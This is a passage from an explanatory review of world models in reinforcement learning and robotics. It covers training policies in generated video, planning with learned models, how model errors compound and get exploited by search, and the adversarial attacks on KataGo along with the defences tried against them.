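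Every agent in this comparison had a world model, so the study can't show whether a model-free agent with the same varied training would have done as well. A world model that takes gravity as an input can also start from a moment recorded on Earth and simulate what would follow on the Moon. Prasanna and colleagues generated imagined scenes of this kind with different pole lengths but didn't train a policy on them, so the study left a promising use of the method untested.

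### Robot policies that practise in generated video

Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that a world model should supply tasks as well as physics and rewards. For example, an image editor can add clutter to a photograph of a kitchen, and a language model can suggest new tasks to do there. Each altered scene gives the policy a new place to practise, and setting it up with real objects would be much slower.

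In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT in a video world model. The policy attempts each task eight times, for up to 40 steps each time, and a vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Training reinforces attempts that did better than the group's average. If three of the eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.7.

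They tested the resulting policy on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task. Success rates in percent:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations + imagined successes | Practice in a hand-built simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

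The results on the eggplant tasks are impressive, especially because the policy didn't practise any of these four tasks in the world model, whereas the simulator policy practised on digital copies of them. Copying the successful imagined attempts helped much less than reinforcement learning, so the policy seems to have gained from learning what fails as well as what works.

However, the simulator policy isn't a matched model-free baseline. It practised different tasks and received partial rewards, because the original policy rarely completed a task in the simulator. The world model had also trained on real robot video, so its images may have looked more like the arm's camera footage than the simulator's did.

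The evidence on deliberate changes to the scene is weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that adding distracting objects to the practice scenes raised success on the original tasks from 74% to 78%, but they measured this inside the world model, and the difference is close to the margin of error. Practising from the robot's actual starting image raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100% on the real arm, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks.

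Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, compare practice in a world model with practice in ManiSkill, a physics simulator. Their world model also provides the reward. It generates an image of the finished task, then scores the policy by how closely the scene comes to resemble it. Average success over four tasks, tested in ManiSkill:

| Policy and place of practice | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
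|---|---|---|
| Small network, ManiSkill | 84% | 27% |
| Small network, world model | 85% | 71% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 93% | 57% |
| OpenVLA, world model | 95% | 87% |

The policies did about equally well in familiar scenes, so the gap in new scenes looks like a real difference in robustness. But the policies that used the world model practised in many scenes, while those that used ManiSkill practised in only one. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of varied practice. ManiSkill could have provided the same variety, because it generated all the scenes on which the world model trained. The paper doesn't test a policy that practises in all of those scenes in ManiSkill.

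Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, do include a model-free baseline with a matched budget. They argue that a world model used for practice should learn whatever makes the policy better, rather than predict every pixel equally well. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the world model's, one step of imagined practice gives

θ⁺ = θ + η × (the improvement direction computed inside model φ)

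DRILL then adjusts φ so that the updated policy θ⁺ does well in the target simulator. The full version, DRILL-IMG, uses 30 simulator rollouts per update to estimate how φ affects that performance. Another version, DRILL-VWI, needs no extra rollouts. It weights each prediction error by how often the policy visits that state, how good the action was compared with the alternatives, and how confident the model is.

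The table compares these with two earlier world-model methods, WMPO and RLVR-World, and with Sim-PPO, which has the same number of simulator episodes as DRILL-IMG but no imagined ones. The last column gives the average share of success lost when the LIBERO tasks changed, for example in lighting or pose:

| Method | Average success in five simulators | Share lost under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-PPO | 25.5% | Not reported |
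| WMPO | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| RLVR-World | 64.7% | 25.6% |
| DRILL-VWI | 69.6% | 21.3% |
| DRILL-IMG | 72.5% | 18.6% |

DRILL-IMG's world model had 17% more pixel error than WMPO's, but the policy trained in it was better and less brittle. This fits the earlier finding that a predictor can waste capacity on irrelevant details such as wallpaper. The comparison with Sim-PPO suggests that imagined practice makes much better use of a limited number of simulator episodes.

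The test under shift doesn't include Sim-PPO, so it doesn't show whether practice in a world model makes a policy less brittle than ordinary training would. It shows only that some world models are better for practice than others. The policies also started from a fairly low level. In tests by Fei and colleagues, π0, the VLA used in these experiments, succeeded in 94.2% of trials on the original LIBERO tasks, whereas DRILL-IMG reached 81.3% on LIBERO's long tasks. The long tasks are harder than average, but a better-trained policy might still gain less from practice in a world model.

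Of the studies in this section, only the small-maze experiment by Young and colleagues clearly tests a matched model-free agent under conditions its training data barely covered.

### Where imagined practice runs out

Practice helps only with changes that the model can generate correctly. Suppose the courier's world model was trained only on open streets. An engineer could paste a barrier into the starting image, but the model might predict that the robot drives through it. More practice would then make the courier more likely to try driving through barriers. A policy can also learn to seek out such errors, which is called model exploitation.

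The robot studies have limits of this kind. Sharma and colleagues report that their method fails when the starting image differs too much from the world model's training data. The world model in RoboScape-R stays stable for only about 300 frames, which rules out long tasks such as folding clothes. The rewards can also be wrong, since a vision-language model may label a failed attempt a success.

Prasanna and colleagues showed the problem by having their models redraw poles longer than any in training. The version that received the length as part of its observation drew a pole only as long as the longest in training. The version with the length built into its model tried to draw a longer one, which may help explain its better score.

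Learning a model can hurt generalisation when the training data has too little variety. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that also learned to predict the next state and reward generalised worse than model-free agents when trained on few random seeds. These agents didn't train on imagined experience, but a policy that did would pick up the same bias from its model.

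Ball and colleagues' method partly avoids this limit because engineers supply variation that the data lack. But the engineers have to anticipate the right kind of change, and someone who expects heavier loads may not prepare the robot for a loose wheel.

Training on imagined experience also has to happen before the environment changes. The agents that failed in mazes that weren't in their data might have succeeded if they had used their models while acting. As Young and colleagues point out, an agent that knows how walls work could plan a route through a new maze when it gets there.

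## Planning with a learned model at the moment of decision

A planner uses its world model every time it acts, unlike a policy trained in imagination. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINO-WM* that a fixed policy must contain a solution to every task and scene by the end of training, which is possible only if it trained on similar ones. A planner needs only a model of how the world responds to actions.

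### How a planner searches

Most planners of this kind use model predictive control, the loop of planning, acting and replanning. The hard part is finding a good plan, because a robot's commands are continuous numbers and there are infinitely many sequences of them. A common way to search is the cross-entropy method:

1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw random action sequences from a bell curve, with a separate mean and spread for each action in the sequence.
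3. Run each sequence through the world model and score the result.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and reset the means and spreads to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Carry out the first action or actions of the final average sequence, take a new image and start again.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, search this way with a small JEPA called LeWM. Their score is a goal cost:

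*C* = ‖*ẑ* − *g*‖²

Here *ẑ* is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and *g* is the latent state of the goal picture.

Suppose a trolley on a straight track has two moves in which to reach a point 5 metres ahead. Its world model predicts that each move adds to its position, and the cost is the squared distance from the goal. The search starts with a mean of zero for both moves and draws six candidates (the figures are invented):

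| First move, second move | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 1 |
| −1, 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 3, −2 | 1 | 16 |
| −2, −1 | −3 | 64 |

The planner keeps the best two, (1, 3) and (2, 1). The new means are 1.5 and 2 metres, and the new spreads are 0.5 and 1 metre, so the next six candidates fall much closer to a good plan. If the best two are now (2, 3) and (1.8, 3.1), their average is (1.9, 3.05), which should end at 4.95 metres.

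The trolley makes only the first planned move, which is 1.9 metres. If its wheels slip and the camera shows it at 1.6 metres, the next search starts from there. Replanning can therefore correct for a small error in the model even if the agent never learns what caused it.

Real searches are much larger. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested several planners using 30 rounds of 300 candidates, keeping the best 30 each time. Each candidate covered five predicted steps, so a single plan took 45,000 predictions. The size of the latent state therefore greatly affects planning speed. Zhou and colleagues' DINO-WM describes each image with a grid of codes from DINOv2, while LeWM uses a single code per image and plans up to 48 times faster.

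### New goals and new mazes

A new goal, such as a new address for the courier, changes only *g* in the cost. The encoder and predictor learn from recordings of actions and their results, without labels for the goals of those actions.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this flexibility goes. Their planner, PLDM, combines a JEPA with model predictive control. It searches with a close relative of the cross-entropy method that averages the candidates, giving exponentially more weight to those with a lower cost. They compared PLDM with five model-free methods trained on the same recordings. Four learn a policy for reaching a given goal. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving through that space in any direction.

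In one experiment, the agent steered a point around a small maze seen from above. When trained and tested on the same maze, all six methods succeeded in at least 97% of trials. Sobal and colleagues then trained them on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and tested them on new ones. PLDM generalised to new mazes after training on only five, while the other methods failed. Only PLDM maintained its performance as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

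This is some of the clearest evidence that planning can make an agent less brittle, because every method had the same data and could solve a familiar maze. It fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which causal knowledge is enough if the agent knows what has changed. The new walls blocked movement just as the old ones had, and they were visible from above, whereas the courier couldn't see the roadworks from the depot.

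Sobal and colleagues also tested the agents on a new task, escaping from a pursuer. For PLDM, they only reversed the sign of the planning objective, so that the planner maximised its distance from the pursuer. The four goal-reaching policies couldn't attempt the task. HILP could, by reversing its direction of travel, but PLDM escaped more often and kept further away.

Planning did less well when the agent had plenty of good data. In another environment, the agent had to move between two rooms through a door. Success rates in percent:

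| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The four goal-reaching policies | 86.0–96.4 | 8.4–26.3 |

PLDM came last when the recordings were good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from skilled behaviour because it learns how the world works rather than what to do. For the same reason, it did better than the goal-reaching policies with recordings of random movement, which contain few examples of reaching a distant goal but plenty of information about how the agent moves. It was also the best method when data was scarce. But HILP's perfect score in the last column shows that a model-free method can handle some gaps in the data much better than a planner.

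Planning with PLDM was also slow, taking 13.4 seconds per episode compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the model-free policies. The experiments used only simple navigation, so Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings would apply to physical robots.

### How much the planning itself contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that planning at the moment of decision adds fairly little. The study examined the components of MuZero, the DeepMind agent that Anand and colleagues later tested on new game levels. MuZero plans by growing a tree of possible action sequences. A learned policy guides which branches it explores, and a learned value function estimates the reward beyond the end of each branch.

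MuZero normally searches this tree to work out what its policy should learn, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions afterwards. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots. A score of 0% is that of an untrained policy, and 100% is that of the full agent:

| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
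|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead only) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning therefore came from improving the policy during training. Search after training substantially improved performance only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

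These scores come from familiar conditions, where a good policy needs little planning. But the result was similar when Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores only very slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but even then, scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

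Sobal and colleagues got a much better result from planning in new mazes, probably because their planner, PLDM, scores its plans differently. MuZero relies on a value function learned in the training mazes, which can be wrong in a new maze even if every predicted step is right. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that considered every action in turn, without using the policy to guide it. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator, apparently because the value function was unreliable for actions the policy would seldom take. PLDM has no value function. It scores plans by their distance to a picture of the goal, which works in any maze where the encoder works.

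### New colours

A change in appearance affects the encoder first, so the search starts from a wrong estimate of the current state, as it did for the robot that got the cup's position wrong. The measured distance to the goal can also be wrong. If the goal picture was taken at midday, that distance may still be large when the courier is standing at the right door at dusk.

Maes and colleagues tested planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They also used a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. All the Push-T systems trained on the same expert recordings. Success rates in percent under ordinary conditions:

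| System | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94 | 72 |
| DINO-WM | 92 | 86 |
| PLDM | 78 | 62 |
| Cloned policy | 75 | 84 |

The cloned policy, which imitates the experts without planning, came last of these four on Push-T but beat two of the three planners on the cube task, so planning had no consistent advantage in familiar conditions. A fifth system, TD-MPC2, scored only 12% on Push-T. Maes and colleagues attribute the low score to TD-MPC2 choosing unfamiliar actions whose results its predictor got wrong.

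They then ran a separate test on Push-T, in which they changed one property at a time. A selection of the results, again in percent:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
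| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

LeWM scored 94% in the first test and 50.8% in the first row of this one, although the scene's appearance was unchanged in both cases. The scores differ because the starting states and goals came from different kinds of recordings. In each trial, the planner started from one moment in a recording and had to reach the state recorded 25 steps later. The first test used recordings of experts, like those in the training data. The second used recordings of random movement, which put the agent and block in positions that experts rarely produce.

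Unfamiliar states alone therefore seem to have lowered LeWM's score by about 43 points and DINO-WM's by 72. The new canvas colour then lowered LeWM's score from 50.8% to 6.0%, so the colour accounts for only part of its total fall from 94%.

DINO-WM was less sensitive to colour, perhaps because its encoder had trained on a huge variety of images. But its success rate was so low before the changes that it could not fall much. In a further test with many background colours, LeWM did well on pale backgrounds and on green ones, which matched the colour of the target, but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues think this is because it had learned particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

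The experiment didn't test the cloned policy under these changes, so it can't show whether planners are more or less brittle than policies. It does show that planning doesn't make up for a brittle encoder. The VLAs in LIBERO-Plus, which don't plan, kept most of their success when the background changed. Their tasks were different, but their pretraining on large image collections probably helped.

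Maes and colleagues measured the prediction errors of LeWM and PLDM in four settings, ranging from training recordings to random movement with every property altered. The errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but within each setting they were similar in successful and failed trials. This may be because a planner only has to rank its candidate plans correctly. A model can make large errors that don't affect the ranking, or small ones that put the two best plans in the wrong order. Average prediction error is therefore a poor way to choose a world model for planning.

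### Goals beyond the end of the plan

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found a limit on planning that remains even when the predictions are perfect. They trained predictors on top of five frozen image and video encoders and tested them in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner normally looked five steps ahead and scored each candidate plan by how close it came to a target at any point.

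They first tested whether the world models could recognise good actions. At various points in an expert's run, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They counted a model as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 of the alternatives scored better. With a five-step rollout, the models were reliable only for targets up to 5 to 10 steps away, depending on the encoder. The experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but was reliable over the same range.

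Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. Planning with the simulator succeeded 92% of the time when the target was 5 steps away but only 41% of the time when it was 20 steps away. Planning with the learned model succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so better prediction would hardly have helped at that distance.

Reaching a goal sometimes requires moving away from it first. Suppose the courier stands at the barrier with a correct world model but looks only five steps ahead. The customer is 4 squares beyond the barrier, but the way round takes 20 steps and begins by going back. Every five-step plan that starts the detour ends further from the customer than standing still does, so the courier stays at the barrier.

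To see what would help, Alrasheed and colleagues compared several ways of planning on 16 tasks. In the first four rows, the target was an image of the finished task:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Looks 5 steps ahead, sees only the first image | 23% |
| Looks 5 steps ahead, sees a new image after every step | 30% |
| Looks 30 steps ahead, sees new images, same computation | 47% |
| Looks 30 steps ahead, sees new images, six times the computation | 52% |
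| Looks 5 steps ahead, sees new images, has subgoals 5 steps away | 76% |

New images alone helped only slightly, which suggests that replanning won't fix everything. Subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode. A robot with such a run would hardly need a planner, so finding good subgoals without an expert remains an open problem.

### Checking another policy's proposals

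A planner can also start from the suggestions of an ordinary policy. Alrasheed and colleagues had π0, a VLA that they had fine-tuned on Meta-World, propose eight action sequences at every step. The world model predicted the result of each one, and the robot began the sequence that came closest to the next subgoal. Success rates in percent:

| Tasks | π0 alone | π0 with a world model choosing |
|---|---|---|
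| 16 main tasks | 65 | 77 |
| 4 variants of trained tasks | 25 | 49 |
| 4 tasks with new objects or motions | 2.5 | 6.2 |

The variants involved using familiar kinds of objects in a different way, such as closing a tap after training on opening one. The gain on these variants is large for a method that leaves the policy unchanged. Both systems almost always failed at the new tasks, which included hammering and basketball.

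The main tasks show the same pattern. On the thirteen that were in the training data, the world model raised successes from 206 to 243 out of 260. On the other three, successes rose only from 2 to 4 out of 60. Even when the perfect simulator chose among the proposals for those three tasks, there were only 5 successes. π0 had hardly ever proposed anything that worked, so better selection could not have helped much.

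These gains also depended on the expert's subgoals, which π0 didn't receive when it acted alone. An untrained predictor that used the subgoals to choose did worse than π0 alone, so the subgoals weren't sufficient by themselves. But the experiment doesn't show how much a world model would help without them.

Without π0's proposals but with expert subgoals, the planner succeeded in 98.8% of trials on the variants but only 10% on the new tasks. Its success rate on the variants stayed above 90% even when it received a new image only once every ten steps. That is promising for robots that briefly lose sight of their work, since blocked images were the most harmful disturbance in LIBERO-MOR. On the new tasks, even a wide search with nearby targets mostly failed, probably because the predictor had never learned how those objects move.

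### Which changes planning helps with

Planning helps most when a change alters what the agent should do but leaves its encoder and predictor accurate. New goals are a good example, provided that the rollout is long enough to reach them or something supplies nearer targets. New arrangements of familiar parts, like the mazes, also qualify if the agent can see the arrangement. A fixed policy is most at risk in these cases because the action it learned may now be wrong.

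Planning with a learned model is poorly suited to changes in appearance, which broader visual training addresses more directly than a better search does. It is also poorly suited to new objects, unless the model has learned about something that behaves the same way.

Changes in physics are harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared planners with policies after a change in friction, weight or motor strength. Replanning should cope with small errors that the camera reveals, such as those caused by the trolley's slipping wheels. But if the predictor stays wrong, the planner may make the same mistake every time it replans.

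## When the world model itself is wrong

An agent that plans with a world model, or trains inside one, can fail because the model's predictions are wrong, which can't happen to a policy that never uses predictions. Small errors can add up over a rollout, and a search for the best predicted outcome tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates.

### How small errors grow

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far a world model can misjudge the value of a policy. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. With discount γ, the error in the predicted value is at most

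δ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the model can go wrong, and the other reflects the number of later rewards that each mistake can affect. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 means the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead instead of about 10, and it raises the bound from 100δ to 10,000δ. The bound grows a hundredfold while the total reward at stake grows only tenfold, so the possible error becomes ten times as large a share of that total.

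*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes a small example in which the error is as large as it can possibly be. In courier terms, the robot earns one point per step until it breaks down for good. On one route it has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step, but its world model puts that chance at zero:

| Discount γ | Value the model predicts | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
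| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.997 (DreamerV3's setting) | 333 | 77 |

A model that is 99% right about each step can still be off by a factor of four over the long run. DreamerV3 is partly protected because it keeps collecting real experience, which would include the breakdowns.

Errors also grow during a rollout because the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones, including their mistakes. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. They gave it 50 positions and let it generate the next 50. The first predictions were only slightly off, but the errors grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The model had trained only on exact positions, so it had never learned to recover from slightly wrong ones. Adding moderate random noise to the input positions during training made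 the rollouts much more accurate.

Replanning should limit this growth, because each new image replaces a predicted state with an observed one. It works well on easy tasks. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) describes a method for correcting a world model's physics. On Reacher, where the arm has only two joints, the correction helped a lot when the planner planned only once, but replanning removed much of that advantage. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the correction kept its advantage however often the planner replanned.

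Some of the apparent benefit of replanning may come from more search. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), replanning raised success on Push-T from 12.5% to 36.1%, but it also ran the search six times per episode instead of once. A planner that used the same amount of search on a single plan succeeded 48.6% of the time, so the new observations brought no measurable benefit on that task.

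### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose the courier can choose between ten routes, each worth 100 points. Its model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. One set of predictions might be 94, 103, 88, 116, 99, 107, 91, 101, 85 and 110. These are about right on average, but the planner picks the route predicted to earn 116 points and gets 100. On average, the model overestimates the chosen route by about 15 points. With 100 routes, the average overestimate is about 25 points.

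This does no harm when the routes are equally good. But suppose there is also an eleventh route, which the courier has travelled so often that the model predicts its value of 110 exactly. The planner will choose one of the ten worse routes 82% of the time, because the model usually overestimates at least one of them by more than 10 points. With 100 unfamiliar routes, it will almost always choose a worse one. A wider search can therefore lead to worse decisions, even though the model is unbiased.

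*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem in terms of rankings. Let *J* be the average discounted reward of a policy, either in the real world or according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(real, π) > *J*(real, π′), but *J*(model, π′) > *J*(model, π)

The paper proves that, if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the real or the predicted value is the same for every policy. Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real value fastest with the one that raises the predicted value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy will raise the predicted value and lower the real one. If they match everywhere,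 the two rankings must be identical.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. A model that ranks some policies wrongly either reverses the order of at least one pair or is wrong only about ties. The theorem rules out only the second case, so at least one pair must be reversed. But the policies in that pair might differ by a negligible amount, and the agent might never consider them.

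A second result takes the size of the reversal into account. It gives the longest horizon at which no two policies can be reversed by more than ε in both the real world and the model:

*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the largest reward possible in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A one-step error of 1% then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Looking about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. The results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. Also, δ is the worst error anywhere, and that is very hard to measure for a learned model.

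Measures of the information a model contains can also fail to detect a bad ranking. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four world models on Push-T. Simple readouts recovered information about the scene almost equally well from all four, but planning success differed sharply.

TD-MPC2's 12% success rate on Push-T may be a real case of model exploitation. Maes and colleagues conjecture that its predictor failed on unfamiliar actions. When they plotted the latent states, expert runs stayed within the region covered by the training data, while TD-MPC2's quickly left it. A bug probably isn't the cause, because the same code did about as well as a standard model-free algorithm on other tasks when it could act and learn from the results. When an agent can act, its bad plans produce data that correct the model, which can't happen when it learns only from fixed recordings.

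*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on 13 sets of recordings of simulated robots that run, hop or walk. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's, TD-MPC2's final scores never exceeded about 7. Also training it to imitate the recorded actions helped little. For the running robot, it scored about 4 when trained on recordings of random behaviour and −2 when trained on recordings of an expert. That fits the conjecture, because an expert tries few of the actions that a planner might consider. But this is weak evidence, because the difference is small and both scores are close to zero.

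The predictor may not be the only cause of failure. TD-MPC2 scores its plans with learned reward and value functions, which can also be wrong about unfamiliar states.

### Whether predictors extrapolate

These errors would matter less if world models learned general rules that still held in unfamiliar conditions. Early evidence from video generators was discouraging. For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained generators on videos of simulated objects that followed simple laws of motion. The generators predicted well within the range of their training data but failed outside it. They seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a law.

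*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests a more everyday kind of knowledge. Its videos show possible and impossible events, based on four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that a common way to test models that predict video is to measure their "surprise". A model that has learned the physics should predict the possible video better than the impossible one. On *IntPhys 2*, most models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, while people were almost always right.

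*Pixels to Principles* (2025) instead asked multimodal language models whether each video was plausible, and the largest scored at most 52%. These scores date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. A high score wouldn't prove that a model understands physics, either. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that benchmark results alone can't fully distinguish a grasp of physics from a general ability to model how videos change over time.

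Planetary orbits provide a cleaner test, because the law is known. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer predicted orbits accurately but implied a different law of gravity for each slice of the data. Liu and colleagues asked what it would take for such a model to find the real law. They replaced the earlier model's coordinate tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise in training. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and tested how well a linear readout of its internal state recovered two kinds of quantity (1 is perfect):

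| Positions the model can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 of a planet's past positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. Given only two, it can estimate the planet's speed but can't fit an ellipse, and it learns to represent the gravitational force, as in Newton's account. The difference should matter if, for example, a spacecraft fires its engine, because the ellipse through its earlier positions is then the wrong curve, while the law of gravity still holds.

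Liu and colleagues speculate that the second model would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this. In familiar conditions, the models given more positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a world model by its accuracy on ordinary test data would therefore favour the model that is probably more brittle.

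The restriction to two positions also works only because the designers knew that, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one. The same restriction would make a courier forget the barrier it had just found.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies steer the agent away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. The first task is to identify them. A common method is to train an ensemble of several world models from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. The planner can then subtract a penalty:

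adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

Suppose this penalty takes 20 points off each of the ten unfamiliar routes. The chance that the planner wrongly prefers one of them to the familiar route falls from 82% to about 1%. But suppose one of the unfamiliar routes is really worth 125 points. The penalty then cuts the chance that its predicted value beats the familiar route's from 93% to 31%.

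An ensemble of five models also needs five times as many predictions, so one of Maes and colleagues' plans would take 225,000 instead of 45,000. The models may still agree on a false prediction if every encoder relies on the same shortcut or the recordings never include a closed road. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of safety than high disagreement is of danger.

MOReL, published in 2020, is stricter. It ends the episode at any transition its models can't predict reliably, so a policy trained in the model learns to avoid those transitions. Other methods, such as Dreamer 4, keep the agent's behaviour close to the recordings. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) notes that an agent that plans can apply such a restriction when it chooses an action.

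Short rollouts limit how far errors can grow, especially if each one starts from a state the agent actually visited. But the agent then needs another way to estimate what happens after the rollout ends. If it uses a value function, that function's errors replace some of the world model's. Without any such estimate, the planner may fail to start a long detour, like the courier that looked only five steps ahead at the barrier.

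The biggest drawback of these remedies is that they undermine one reason for having a world model, which is to help an agent act sensibly when its usual behaviour no longer works. That often means taking an action that is rare in its data. If the familiar route is closed, for example, the courier has to take an uncertain one. A cautious planner will avoid such an action for the same reason that it avoids being exploited.

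An agent can do the opposite when its mistakes do little harm. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, assumes that poorly known actions are good, so the agent tries them and improves its model. Sutton's bonus for actions an agent had not tried for a long time worked similarly. This is reasonable in a maze, but much less so for a robot that could drop the glass it is carrying.

### Go programs that know the rules exactly

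All these remedies deal with a faulty predictor. Go programs make it possible to test what happens when the predictor is correct. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search tries sequences of moves under the exact rules and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits".

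Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo itself. The opponent could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It won most games at every level of search:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
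| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but the pattern is clear.

The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing them all. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

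Search doesn't correct the mistake because it can't follow every line to the end of the game. Where it stops, it relies on the network's evaluation, and the network rates positions with a ring that can't be saved as winning. The same evaluations also guide the search, so it probably rarely explores the moves that lead to the capture.

KataGo's model is arguably imperfect, because the opponent is part of its environment. The search models the opponent as playing roughly as KataGo would, and this opponent doesn't, which probably makes the trap harder to detect in advance. But the network also misjudges rings already on the board, where an amateur would see the danger, so the evaluation itself is faulty.

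KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

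| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

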